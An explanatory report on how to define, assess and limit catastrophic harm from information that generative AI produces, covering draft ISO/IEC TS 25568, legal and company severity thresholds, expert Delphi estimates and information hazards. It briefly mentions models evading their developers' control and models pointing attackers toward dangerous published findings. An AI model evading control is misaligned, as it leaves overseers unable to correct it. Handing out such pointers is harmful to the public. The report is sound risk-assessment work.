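# Catastrophic harm from AI-generated information: how to define it, assess it and limit it

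## What the draft standard asks for and what it leaves blank

Generative AI systems produce new content, such as text, images and computer code, from patterns in very large bodies of data. Nearly all of this content is harmless, but some could help a person cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by explaining a weapon-making step that the person could not have worked out alone. Assessing that danger means estimating how severe an event the information could contribute to and how probable that event is. Engineers and insurers have assessed dams and chemical plants this way for decades, but no settled international method exists yet for generative AI.

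The closest attempt is ISO/IEC TS 25568, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are still drafting. ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, a working group's public outline from June 2024, lists eight objectives for such systems. The one that concerns disasters is clause 5.3: "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge". Generated knowledge means any information a generative AI system produces, whether the system repeats it, assembles it from scattered sources or comes up with something new. The outline has headings but no text on how to find out whether a system meets the objective.

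### From a Chinese proposal to a committee draft

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the country's member body in ISO, put the project forward in April 2024. In its proposal form of the same title (2024), SAC nominated Qing An of Alibaba as project leader and asked that the work go to the existing ISO/IEC working group on AI trustworthiness. That group included the idea in its planning. Its chair, David Filip, reported in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024) that a preliminary ballot on launching the project had passed by 23 votes to 6 (79.3%), with 11 further members apparently abstaining. The formal ballot went out in October 2024, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's ballot form of the same title (2024) names the AI subcommittee itself as the proposer instead of China, so either can reasonably be credited. The project number can also cause confusion, because ISS's record of the same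 title (2024), kept by the Serbian standards institute, lists the project that month as TS 25471.

"TS" stands for technical specification. ISO and IEC publish one when a subject is still developing, or when their members cannot yet agree on a full International Standard. Following it is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it.

DIN, Germany's standards body, dates the start of the project to 12 February 2025 in its record of the same title. In Serbia, ISS's 2025 record lists the project at the working-draft stage in July 2025, and its 2026 record shows the ballot on a committee draft opening on 8 May 2026. According to BIS, the Indian standards body, member countries receive the text at that stage and comment through their national committees. Drafts later than the 2024 outline are not public, and the outline carries a warning that it can change without notice, so the wording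 of clause 5.3 may have changed since.

None of these records shows that the standard has been published. The undated entry of the same title from BSI, Britain's standards body, gives no publication date either and invites comments on the proposal. China's market regulator held a press conference on AI standards on 24 November 2026, and Xinhua's report, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), gives no publication date. Xinhua calls the text a "proposal" (提案), which is loose wording because the project had left the proposal stage almost two years before, but it suggests that the document was unfinished. The regulator presented the text as a response to deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, and the report does not mention weapons. SAC's original timetable scheduled the committee draft for August 2025 and publication for January 2027. The committee draft came more than eight months late, so January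 looks optimistic.

### What clause 5.3 covers

The drafters marked only two of the eight objectives as new with generative AI: accuracy and the objective in clause 5.3. They listed three groups of concerns under clause 5.3. One covers ethics: homogenising effects on culture and opinion, "value lock-in", and obscene, degrading or abusive content. Value lock-in is the worry that one set of values becomes hard to change, for example because systems in use everywhere keep reproducing it. Another group, under the words "societal safety and stability", covers easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials, as well as help with hacking, malware and phishing. The remaining group covers people as targets: false or misleading information at scale, and emotional entanglement with a system that leads to coercion or manipulation.

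Several of these concerns come up again under other objectives, as the table shows.

| Concern in clause 5.3 | Where else the outline deals with it |
|---|---|
| Homogenising effects | Fairness (5.8), which also names homogenisation |
| Value lock-in | Nowhere by name |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Nowhere by name among the objectives |
| Easier access to CBRN information | Only in the introduction, as an example of a new risk |
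| Help with cyberattacks | The list of risk sources mentions cheap malware; security (5.9) is about attacks on the AI system itself |
| False information at scale | Accuracy (5.5), and deception (5.4) |
| Emotional entanglement and manipulation | Incitement, deception and instigation (5.4), including addiction and self-harm |

Clause 5.3 is the only objective that covers CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, the two concerns most people would think of first on hearing the word "catastrophic". An assessor who treated the clause as a general statement about bad content, and left the details to the other objectives, would miss both.

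The more serious problem is that the word "catastrophic" appears in the clause's title but not in its list. The clause sets no severity threshold, meaning an amount or kind of harm at which an event counts as a catastrophe, so an abusive image and a recipe for a nerve agent come under the same heading. This breadth is defensible, because a clause limited to explosions and epidemics would miss harm that accumulates. A single bland or slanted answer does no measurable harm, but a billion of them might narrow what a society is able to think. However, a list that includes every output someone might object to gives an assessor no reason to spend more effort on pathogens than on pornography. A threshold would settle most of this, because each item would then count only where it could plausibly lead to harm above that level. Obscene content would rarely qualify, whereas help with a biological weapon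 could. Value lock-in is harder to assess this way, because deaths and money are poor measures of it.

Clause 5.3 also mixes two problems that accuracy affects in opposite ways. Improving a model's accuracy, as clause 5.5 requires, reduces false information but may make the CBRN problem worse, because CBRN information is dangerous when it is correct. A parallel project at the engineering association IEEE has the same problem. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (Tong, Cortês and colleagues, 2025) puts answers and summaries that convey facts in a class called "knowledge-level" output. The harms it lists for that class are misinformation, loss of trust and bad decisions based on false data. It places hazardous instructions outside that class, beside leaked passwords and exploit code.

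Each item begins "Generated knowledge shall fully consider", which does not identify the person or organisation that has to do the considering. ("Shall" is also an odd choice for guidance, because ISO's drafting rules use it for requirements and "should" for recommendations.) The outline's table of stakeholders assigns malicious use during operation to the AI provider and to regulators. The drafters add that malicious users are hard to manage at the level of the model, and that it would be unreasonable to hold any single party accountable for them. This is sensible, but it leaves open which party has to carry out the assessment.

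### The clauses without text

Clause 7 of the outline covers risk analysis. For every objective, it has one subclause on consequence and one on likelihood, sixteen in all, but each is a heading with no text under it. For catastrophic threats, these are 7.3.1, "Consequence assessment", and 7.3.2, "Likelihood assessment". Clause 8, "Risk treatment", and clause 9, "Risk addressing controls", also have no text beyond their headings.

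These gaps, though normal in an outline, matter because they fall where SAC said the new document would add something. SAC argued that ISO/IEC 23894, the existing guidance on AI risk management, is not specific enough about the consequences of generative AI or the factors that affect likelihood, and that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, has no controls for the risks of generative AI. Clause 7 should contain the missing analysis, and clause 9 the missing controls. Even the finished text may be modest, since SAC promised "specific factors to consider in likelihood assessment where applicable", which suggests a checklist more than a method for estimating a probability.

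For now, an assessor has to work from general frameworks. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) describe both ISO/IEC 23894 and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as "generic voluntary guidance", and adapt the two for developers of the largest models. According to the *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026), NIST's framework has organisations assess likelihood and impact, using numbers where possible and words otherwise. The empty subclauses are based on the same two ideas. Work of this kind and newer research on AI models can at least partly fill them.

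### The vocabulary, with a front door

The same basic terms apply to a burglary and a pandemic, but a burglary is easier to picture. The figures below are invented.

Tong and colleagues give the usual definition of risk as the probability of an adverse event multiplied by its severity. Suppose a household has a 2 in 100 chance of a burglary each year, and a burglary would cost it €5,000. The likelihood is 2 in 100, the consequence, or severity, is €5,000, and the risk is €100 a year.

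For an AI system, the baseline is what a person could do without it, usually with ordinary internet access, and uplift is the increase in what the same person can do with it. Suppose we want to measure the uplift from a gadget that opens door locks. We could give a hundred untrained people ten minutes to open a locked door with ordinary tools and free online videos, and give another hundred the gadget as well. If 10 people in the first group get in and 40 in the second, the baseline is 10% and the uplift is 30 percentage points. Both figures depend on choices that the assessor has to state. The gadget would look more impressive than it is if the first group had no tools or videos, and it would look useless if both groups were locksmiths, since nearly all of them can open the door anyway.

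The gadget lets thirty more people in a hundred open the door, but the likelihood of a burglary also depends on how many people want to burgle, whether they buy the gadget and whether a neighbour sees them. Suppose that, with these factors included, the chance of a burglary doubles to 4 in 100. The household's risk is then €200 a year, €100 of it added by the gadget. In general, if p₀ and c₀ are the likelihood and consequence without a system, and p₁ and c₁ are those with it, the added risk is p₁c₁ − p₀c₀. The formula has two values for consequence because a tool may let people do more damage as well as succeed more often.

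Risk treatment is deciding what to do about a risk. The household could move away, fit a better lock, buy insurance or accept the risk. A control is a measure that changes the risk, such as the lock. For AI models the more common word is safeguard, meaning a measure that reduces the dangerous help people obtain from a model. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the measure in place. If the new lock lowers the chance to 3 in 100, the residual risk is €150 a year, which is less than the household faced after the gadget went on sale but more than it faced before. The household still has to judge whether €150 a year is acceptable.

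Multiplying likelihood by consequence can mislead when the harm is catastrophic. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing €10 million comes to €100 a year, the same as the burglary risk, but few households would treat the two alike, because they could recover from a burglary and probably not from losing €10 million. The small probability is also much harder to estimate. A town has records of its burglaries, but there are none for an event that has never happened, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the result from €100 to €1,000 or €10. It therefore makes sense to report consequence and likelihood separately, even if someone later multiplies them.

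### The order of work

The assessor first chooses a severity threshold for "catastrophic", because laws and company frameworks set it at different levels. The next step is to set the scope, which is the generated information that could contribute to an event above that threshold. The assessor then measures the uplift this information gives over a stated baseline, because a model that only repeats what any search engine returns adds little to the danger. Likelihood depends on how often the model gives the dangerous answer and how probable a disaster is once people can get that answer. After estimating both, the assessor can choose measures by how much uplift or likelihood they remove, and then decide whether to accept the residual risk. If a safeguard is added or the model becomes more capable, the assessor must return to measuring uplift.

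## Setting the severity threshold for people, society and the environment

In California, an AI-assisted disaster can count as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. OpenAI's safety framework sets the threshold at thousands, and the best-known academic definition of a global catastrophe puts it somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths. A developer could therefore report truthfully that its model poses little catastrophic risk under one definition, even if it poses a good deal under another. Assessors have to state which definition they are using each time they use the word "catastrophic".

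### What the laws count

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. In the text held by a database of AI laws, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

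- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The list matters as much as the numbers. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property qualifies if a model runs it on its own, but not if a criminal gang runs it with the model's advice, because people are then directing it. Clause 5.3 concerns information that a system generates and people then use. For such information, SB 53 in effect covers only CBRN weapons, and it excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

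SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A disaster involving one of those models would fall outside the definition however many people died. California's legislators noted in the act that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. An assessor can use the act's figure of 50 people but has no reason to use the computing limit, because it measures how a developer built a model rather than the severity of the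 harm.

Congress may supersede the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), the commentator thezvi discussed a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would override significant parts of state AI law.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law, so summaries of the bill as first passed may give an outdated threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

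The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for severity. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on the models. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers may use to show compliance, names four such risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the features that informed this choice, including how fast a harm develops, whether it cascades, how hard it is to reverse and whether its impact is asymmetric. These features are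 sensible, but two careful assessors could apply them to the same event and disagree.

### What the companies count

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. A footnote in its *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the same dollar figure but said "many individuals" instead of "thousands". For legal compliance, OpenAI uses a much lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks of severe harm "including" more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. This wording is close to SB 53's, but SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The word "including" leaves room for injuries, but a reader who used only OpenAI's figures would set the threshold too high for California. When it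 published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the higher threshold still governs much of its work.

Anthropic also separates its own policy from legal compliance. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives catastrophic risk its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves statutory thresholds to other documents. Another footnote, on novel chemical and biological weapons, comes closest to a measurable threshold by using COVID-19 as the comparison. Anthropic has lowered this threshold. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set it at damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. According to its list of changes, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold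 in May, and the July version covers events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Countries have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths, so the threshold still implies millions of deaths.

The severity threshold affects how to read a developer's conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers risks under both the policy and a separate compliance framework, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. If "catastrophic" has its plain meaning there, as seems likely, a Californian regulator can learn little from the rating about the risk of an accident that kills 60 people.

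Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets four tests for the outcomes it covers: the causal pathway must be plausible, the effects must be large-scale and devastating, the outcome must be impossible without general-purpose AI, and the harm must be immediate or irreparable. Several of the outcomes Meta lists need not be as severe as "devastating" suggests, since they require only "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". One of these is large-scale fraud, which consists of many small thefts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) refers to severe harm but, like Meta's framework, gives no numerical threshold.

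Academic definitions set higher thresholds. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković counted an event causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe, but not one causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses. They deliberately left the range between them undefined. Chin gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples.

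| Definition | Term | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | "more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars" | Enacted September 2025; definition of covered models due for review by January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Critical harm, in the 2025 bill | 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion, before amendments modelled on SB 53 | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
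| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number; must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain" | In force; the Code of Practice is voluntary |
| OpenAI, own framework | Severe harm | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Revised April 2025; still in use in May 2026 |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Systemic risk | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" | Published May 2026 |
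| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm | No number | Version 3, September 2025 |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcome | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects" | Version 2 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion qualifies; 10,000 or $10 billion does not | Academic book, 2008 |

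### The Delphi study and its scale

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed severity scale for AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts estimated severity only for the risks they knew among 24 kinds of AI risk, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

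For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five severity levels to estimate how bad the harm would be within five years. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" future and once for a future in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The scale describes each level in ten areas of harm. The table below shows four, and the other six are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, toxic content, unequal treatment of groups, violations of rights, and loss of privacy.

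| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor and reversible | None, or slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate or significant, at least partly reversible | Election interference, misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Long-term or ecosystem-level, such as endangering a species | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
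| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse, extinctions | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Devastation of a continent, or global ecological collapse | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level by 2030. Their highest estimate was for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%). They put power centralisation at 18.0%, competitive dynamics at 16.6% and false information at 12.8%. With pragmatic efforts, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%.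 Environmental harm was also at 12%, and inequality and power centralisation were at 11%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These probabilities cannot be added up to give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the study did not estimate. Saeri and colleagues describe them as averages of expert belief and warn that small changes to the descriptions of the levels could move individual risks above or below 10%. The participants were risk specialists with no forecasting record to check, and some had put themselves forward. Earlier research found that such specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but their threshold was 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures can hardly be compared.

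Harm in any one of the ten areas can reach the top level of the Delphi scale, but the thresholds are not equally severe. A loss of $100 billion ranks with a million deaths, which works out at $100,000 a death. The same division gives about $1 million for Bostrom and Ćirković, $20 million for each death or serious injury under SB 53, and roughly $100 million for OpenAI's framework. Relative to deaths, the Delphi scale therefore counts much smaller financial losses as catastrophic than the others do. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could consist largely of expensive cyberattacks, so it can't be read as the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch in the opposite direction, since authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer 100 million deaths than 1 million.

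The scale also has a gap. In a pilot, "catastrophic" began at $10 billion, but some existing harms cost more than that every year, so the team raised the threshold to $100 billion. A $50 billion loss now fits no level. The "severe" level, by contrast, covers anything from 100 deaths to a million, so a large bombing and a war get the same rating.

### Numbers, injuries and single incidents

A numerical threshold lets two people reach the same answer, but the cutoff is arbitrary. A descriptive threshold can be adapted to each case, but a developer can nearly always argue that its own case falls short. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found problems with both when they tested a procedure for deciding which incidents need international attention on ten documented cases. The AI Act's incident reporting rules refer to "serious harm to a person's health",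 but developers have no measure of seriousness to apply. SB 53's numerical threshold is easy to apply but does not cover a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which combines several modest numerical thresholds, including more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, two or more member states affected, and a cost above €100,000. These figures are far too low for a catastrophe, but the same design would work with higher ones.

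The threshold should count serious injuries as well as deaths, and define a serious injury, for example as permanent disability or a stated time in hospital. Counting only deaths is simpler, because hospitals and courts disagree about what a serious injury is, but it can exclude major chemical attacks. A threshold of 50 deaths would exclude the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the best-known chemical attack by a non-state group, which killed 14 people and injured thousands, dozens of them severely.

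The restriction to a single incident is harder to defend. Suppose a weakness in a model lets people get help with poisoning, and ten unconnected people each use it to kill ten others. Together they kill 100 people, but none of the ten incidents would count under SB 53, because each is below 50 deaths and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, the law has no provision for adding them together. DORA requires banks to combine incidents that share a root cause. The same rule would suit AI models, because everyone who uses a model has access to the same flaw. But if using the same model counted as a shared cause, every popular system would eventually pass 50 deaths because so many people use it. A fair rule would combine incidents only where the same specific weakness contributed to each, and only within a stated period such as a year.

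Reversibility matters for all of these thresholds, because a city can replace $2 billion of ruined equipment but cannot bring back an extinct species. Meta's framework requires harm to be immediate or beyond repair. OpenAI has a similar test among its five criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Both tests should cover slow harms that become permanent, but in practice they may not, because nobody can show that a slow harm is permanent until it is too late to prevent it.

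### The case for a low threshold and for a high one

OpenAI has a good reason for a high bar, which is that the worst risks should receive attention in proportion to their size. An organisation that treats 51 deaths and 51 million deaths as the same class of event will spend most of its effort on the smaller one, because it comes up more often and has better data. Strict safeguards also burden honest users, and that burden is easier to justify when the potential disaster is bigger. Finally, fires, crashes and attacks that kill more than 50 people happen every year without any help from AI, so a low threshold draws the assessor into many arguments about what the model contributed.

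A low threshold can draw on more evidence. Disasters that kill 50 to 100 people have happened often enough to study, but few have killed more than a million, and none of those involved AI. A high threshold also delays any response. If a model helped someone kill 60 people, the event would reveal a weakness that might next time help someone kill 60,000, but it would not count as severe under a framework that starts at thousands of deaths. The public would certainly call those 60 deaths a catastrophe. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, classes a single death as "catastrophic" because engineers can usually do something about a hazard that kills one person.

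The choice of threshold greatly affects any later estimate of likelihood. If, for illustration, the chance of an event killing more than N people is proportional to 1/N, raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 1 million divides the likelihood by 20,000. If the chance falls only with the square root of N, the likelihood is divided by about 140. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI-assisted attacks, so a probability is almost meaningless unless its threshold is stated.

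A low threshold seems better for deciding what to examine, and a high one for deciding where to spend the most. An assessor can use both by examining everything that could plausibly exceed SB 53's figures, then separately estimating the chance of more than a million deaths.

### Thresholds for the environment

Counting deaths would leave out an oil spill that kills no one, and counting property damage would leave out most of the spill's harm, because wild fish and seabirds usually belong to nobody. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also omits the environment, although the Act's reporting rules count serious environmental harm as a "serious incident". In the Delphi study, the experts rated environmental harm from the energy and materials that data centres and AI hardware use, so their ratings do not cover the harms relevant to clause 5.3, such as an answer that could help someone poison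 a river. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, fewer than for any other risk.

Industrial safety law is more helpful for setting an environmental threshold. Under Annex VI of the EU's Seveso III Directive, which covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals, member states must report an accident to the European Commission if it does permanent or long-term damage to at least half a hectare of protected habitat or 10 hectares of more widespread habitat, including farmland. They must also report significant or long-term damage to at least 10 km of river, 1 hectare of a lake, or 2 hectares of coastline or open sea. The directive does not define "long-term" in years. MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, sets no minimum area. It classes significant environmental damage as "catastrophic" if it is irreversible and as "critical", one class lower, if it is reversible.

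Neither the Seveso figures nor the military standard can define an environmental catastrophe as it stands. The Seveso figures mark accidents worth reporting, and a single death is also enough for a report. If one death corresponds to 10 km of river, 50 deaths would correspond to 500 km, which is a believable catastrophe. But multiplying the Seveso figure for open sea by 50 gives 1 square kilometre, which is too small to be one. The military standard depends on judgement instead of fixed sizes, so irreversible damage to one pond could meet it if someone judged the pond significant.

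Combining the two works better. Environmental harm could count as catastrophic if it affects a whole region, such as a river basin or a fishing ground that several communities depend on, and if recovery takes at least ten years or never happens. The ten-year minimum is a judgement, chosen because most people who make their living from a river or fishery will have left by then. This threshold is far higher than Seveso's and much lower than the top level of the Delphi scale, which requires the devastation of a continent.

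### Thresholds for society

Societal harm is the hardest part of clause 5.3 to put on a scale. The Delphi table puts election interference at level 2, alongside non-fatal injuries, and an authoritarian takeover at only level 4. People who have lived through a takeover would find that ranking strange.

A company's definition of severe harm can exclude a risk from its safety framework, as happened with persuasion at OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle such risks through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reason unconvincing and recalled that the first version had a "critical"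 level for a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. The objection is partly fair, because a model with that power could surely cause thousands of deaths, though one that merely writes good campaign leaflets could not. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its legal framework, because the European Code requires it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and estimates severity and probability only for the other three risks.

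*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, surveillance, lost trust and economic shocks gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses in a crisis it could once have survived. An assessor who looked only at the final crisis would miss the earlier harms that made the society vulnerable to it. The weakness of the argument is that almost any bad trend could be an early stage of collapse, though most do not lead to one.

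Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". They are already happening at low intensity across large populations, with no beginning or end that would make them incidents. By OpenAI's figures, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A harm like this will either always exceed a threshold designed for incidents or never exceed it. The proposed remedy comes from banking, where firms expect a certain level of fraud and act when losses depart from it. An assessor would likewise record the normal rate of a harm and respond when it changes. This is the best available approach to gradual harm, but it does not show when a rate has become catastrophic, and it makes a starting level that is already bad look normal.

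Societal harm could count as catastrophic when an institution that a whole country depends on, such as its elections, courts or payment system, stops working and ordinary means cannot restore it. This threshold separates a bad trend from a catastrophe by whether the society can still correct itself. For example, voters can remove a government that won through lies, but only if there is another election. Applying the threshold still requires judgement, but it gives assessors a definite criterion to debate.

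Obscene content fails this test. The scale's column for toxic content runs from mild profanity up to civil war and a general inability to tell what is true, with nothing about obscenity near the top. The hardest case is the sexual deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues put the whole pattern at level 4 or 5 in one passage. In another they report that it did not pass level 3 in any single category, because the scale has no good place for lost dignity and no way to add categories together. The harm is certainly grave, and in many countries criminal. It fits better in a separate class of severe harm with its own limits, even though one can argue that the number of victims alone makes it a catastrophe. It needs different measures from those that stop a pathogen, and putting both in one class would make each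 harder to manage.

Homogenisation is harder to classify. None of the ten harm areas covers it, although the list of risks shown to the experts mentions the homogenisation of culture. If nearly everyone in a country drafted, read and checked arguments through one model, a mistake in that model could go unnoticed everywhere at once, and the society would have lost some of its ability to correct itself. That loss would count as catastrophic, but a decline in the variety of essays or song lyrics would not. For now, it is therefore sensible to measure the trend and keep homogenisation out of the catastrophic class, and to treat value lock-in that falls short of political lock-in the same way.

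### Five invented events

The table below applies each definition to five invented events. In the first, a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical attack that kills 12 people and seriously injures 40. In the second, a model acting without human oversight carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property but kills no one. In the third, a model helps with a biological attack that kills 3,000 people. In the fourth, someone uses a model's advice to release a toxin that destroys a regional fishery for a decade. In the fifth, AI-generated falsehoods accumulate over years and slowly reduce trust in elections. The "combined" row uses SB 53's figures for people and property, adds together incidents with the same specific cause, and includes the tests for the environment and society suggested above.

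| Definition | 12 dead, 40 injured | $2 billion, no deaths | 3,000 dead | Fishery lost for a decade | Slow loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if property losses pass $1 billion | No |
| EU AI Act | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Probably |
| OpenAI, own | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, legal | Below the stated figure | Yes | Yes | Only if losses pass $1 billion | Listed, but not measured |
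| Anthropic | No | No | Probably not | No | Only if it destabilises global systems |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Probably not | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 3 or 4 | Level 3 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | No | No | No | No | No |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, just | Not yet |

The chemical attack qualifies in California because it harms 52 people (12 plus 40), two above the threshold. It would not have qualified under New York's original threshold of 100. None of the five cases reaches the top level of the Delphi scale, so the study's probabilities don't apply to them.

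The fishery gives the oddest results. Under SB 53, whether its loss qualifies depends on the value of the boats, licences and processing plants, not on the state of the sea. It meets the combined threshold only because the loss lasts ten years, so an assessor who expected recovery in eight would have to exclude it. The assessment should include cases this close to a threshold and note whether they met it and why.

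The loss of trust does not yet meet the combined threshold, because voters can still remove a government they distrust. It would meet the threshold if incumbents who lost elections routinely refused to leave office and no court could make them. An assessor could record that condition in advance, along with measurements that would show it approaching, such as the share of voters who accept a result when their side loses.

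## Deciding which generated information counts

Once the severity threshold is set, the assessor has to decide which of a model's outputs could contribute to an event above it. Neither public availability nor subject matter is enough to decide this. Leaving out everything already public would exclude most of what a model can produce, including patient explanations that help beginners past the point where they usually give up. If the assessor instead included everything on a dangerous subject, the assessment would fill with material as basic as school biology.

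A better rule depends on what the output adds for the person who receives it. An output belongs in the assessment if it could plausibly help someone cause harm above the threshold, and if that person could not easily have found equivalent help without an AI model. How hard this is to apply depends on the kind of information:

- Repeated information is already in a public source in much the same form, like a passage from an encyclopedia.
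- Assembled information consists of public facts that the model has gathered, ordered or explained so that a particular person can use them.
- New information is in no public source and does not follow from public sources by routine steps.

It is not always clear whether information is assembled or new. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described what fish oil does to the blood, while another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings to suggest fish oil as a treatment, which no published paper had done, and a small trial later supported him. A language model trained on both sets of papers can easily make connections of this sort, so an assessor who cannot tell whether an output is assembled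 or new should treat it as new.

### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The forum post *types of information hazards* lists his subtypes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something potent that people already know or could look up.

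Assessors should be careful about excluding information that a model only repeats from public sources, because the model can create an attention hazard by pointing out which information is dangerous. Of a thousand public papers on a subject, perhaps one is useful to an attacker. A model that names that paper in answer to a vague question spares the attacker the search, which may have been the hard part. The assessor's own report can create the same hazard if it lists worrying public facts and explains why each one seemed worrying, so the public version should describe exclusions only by category.

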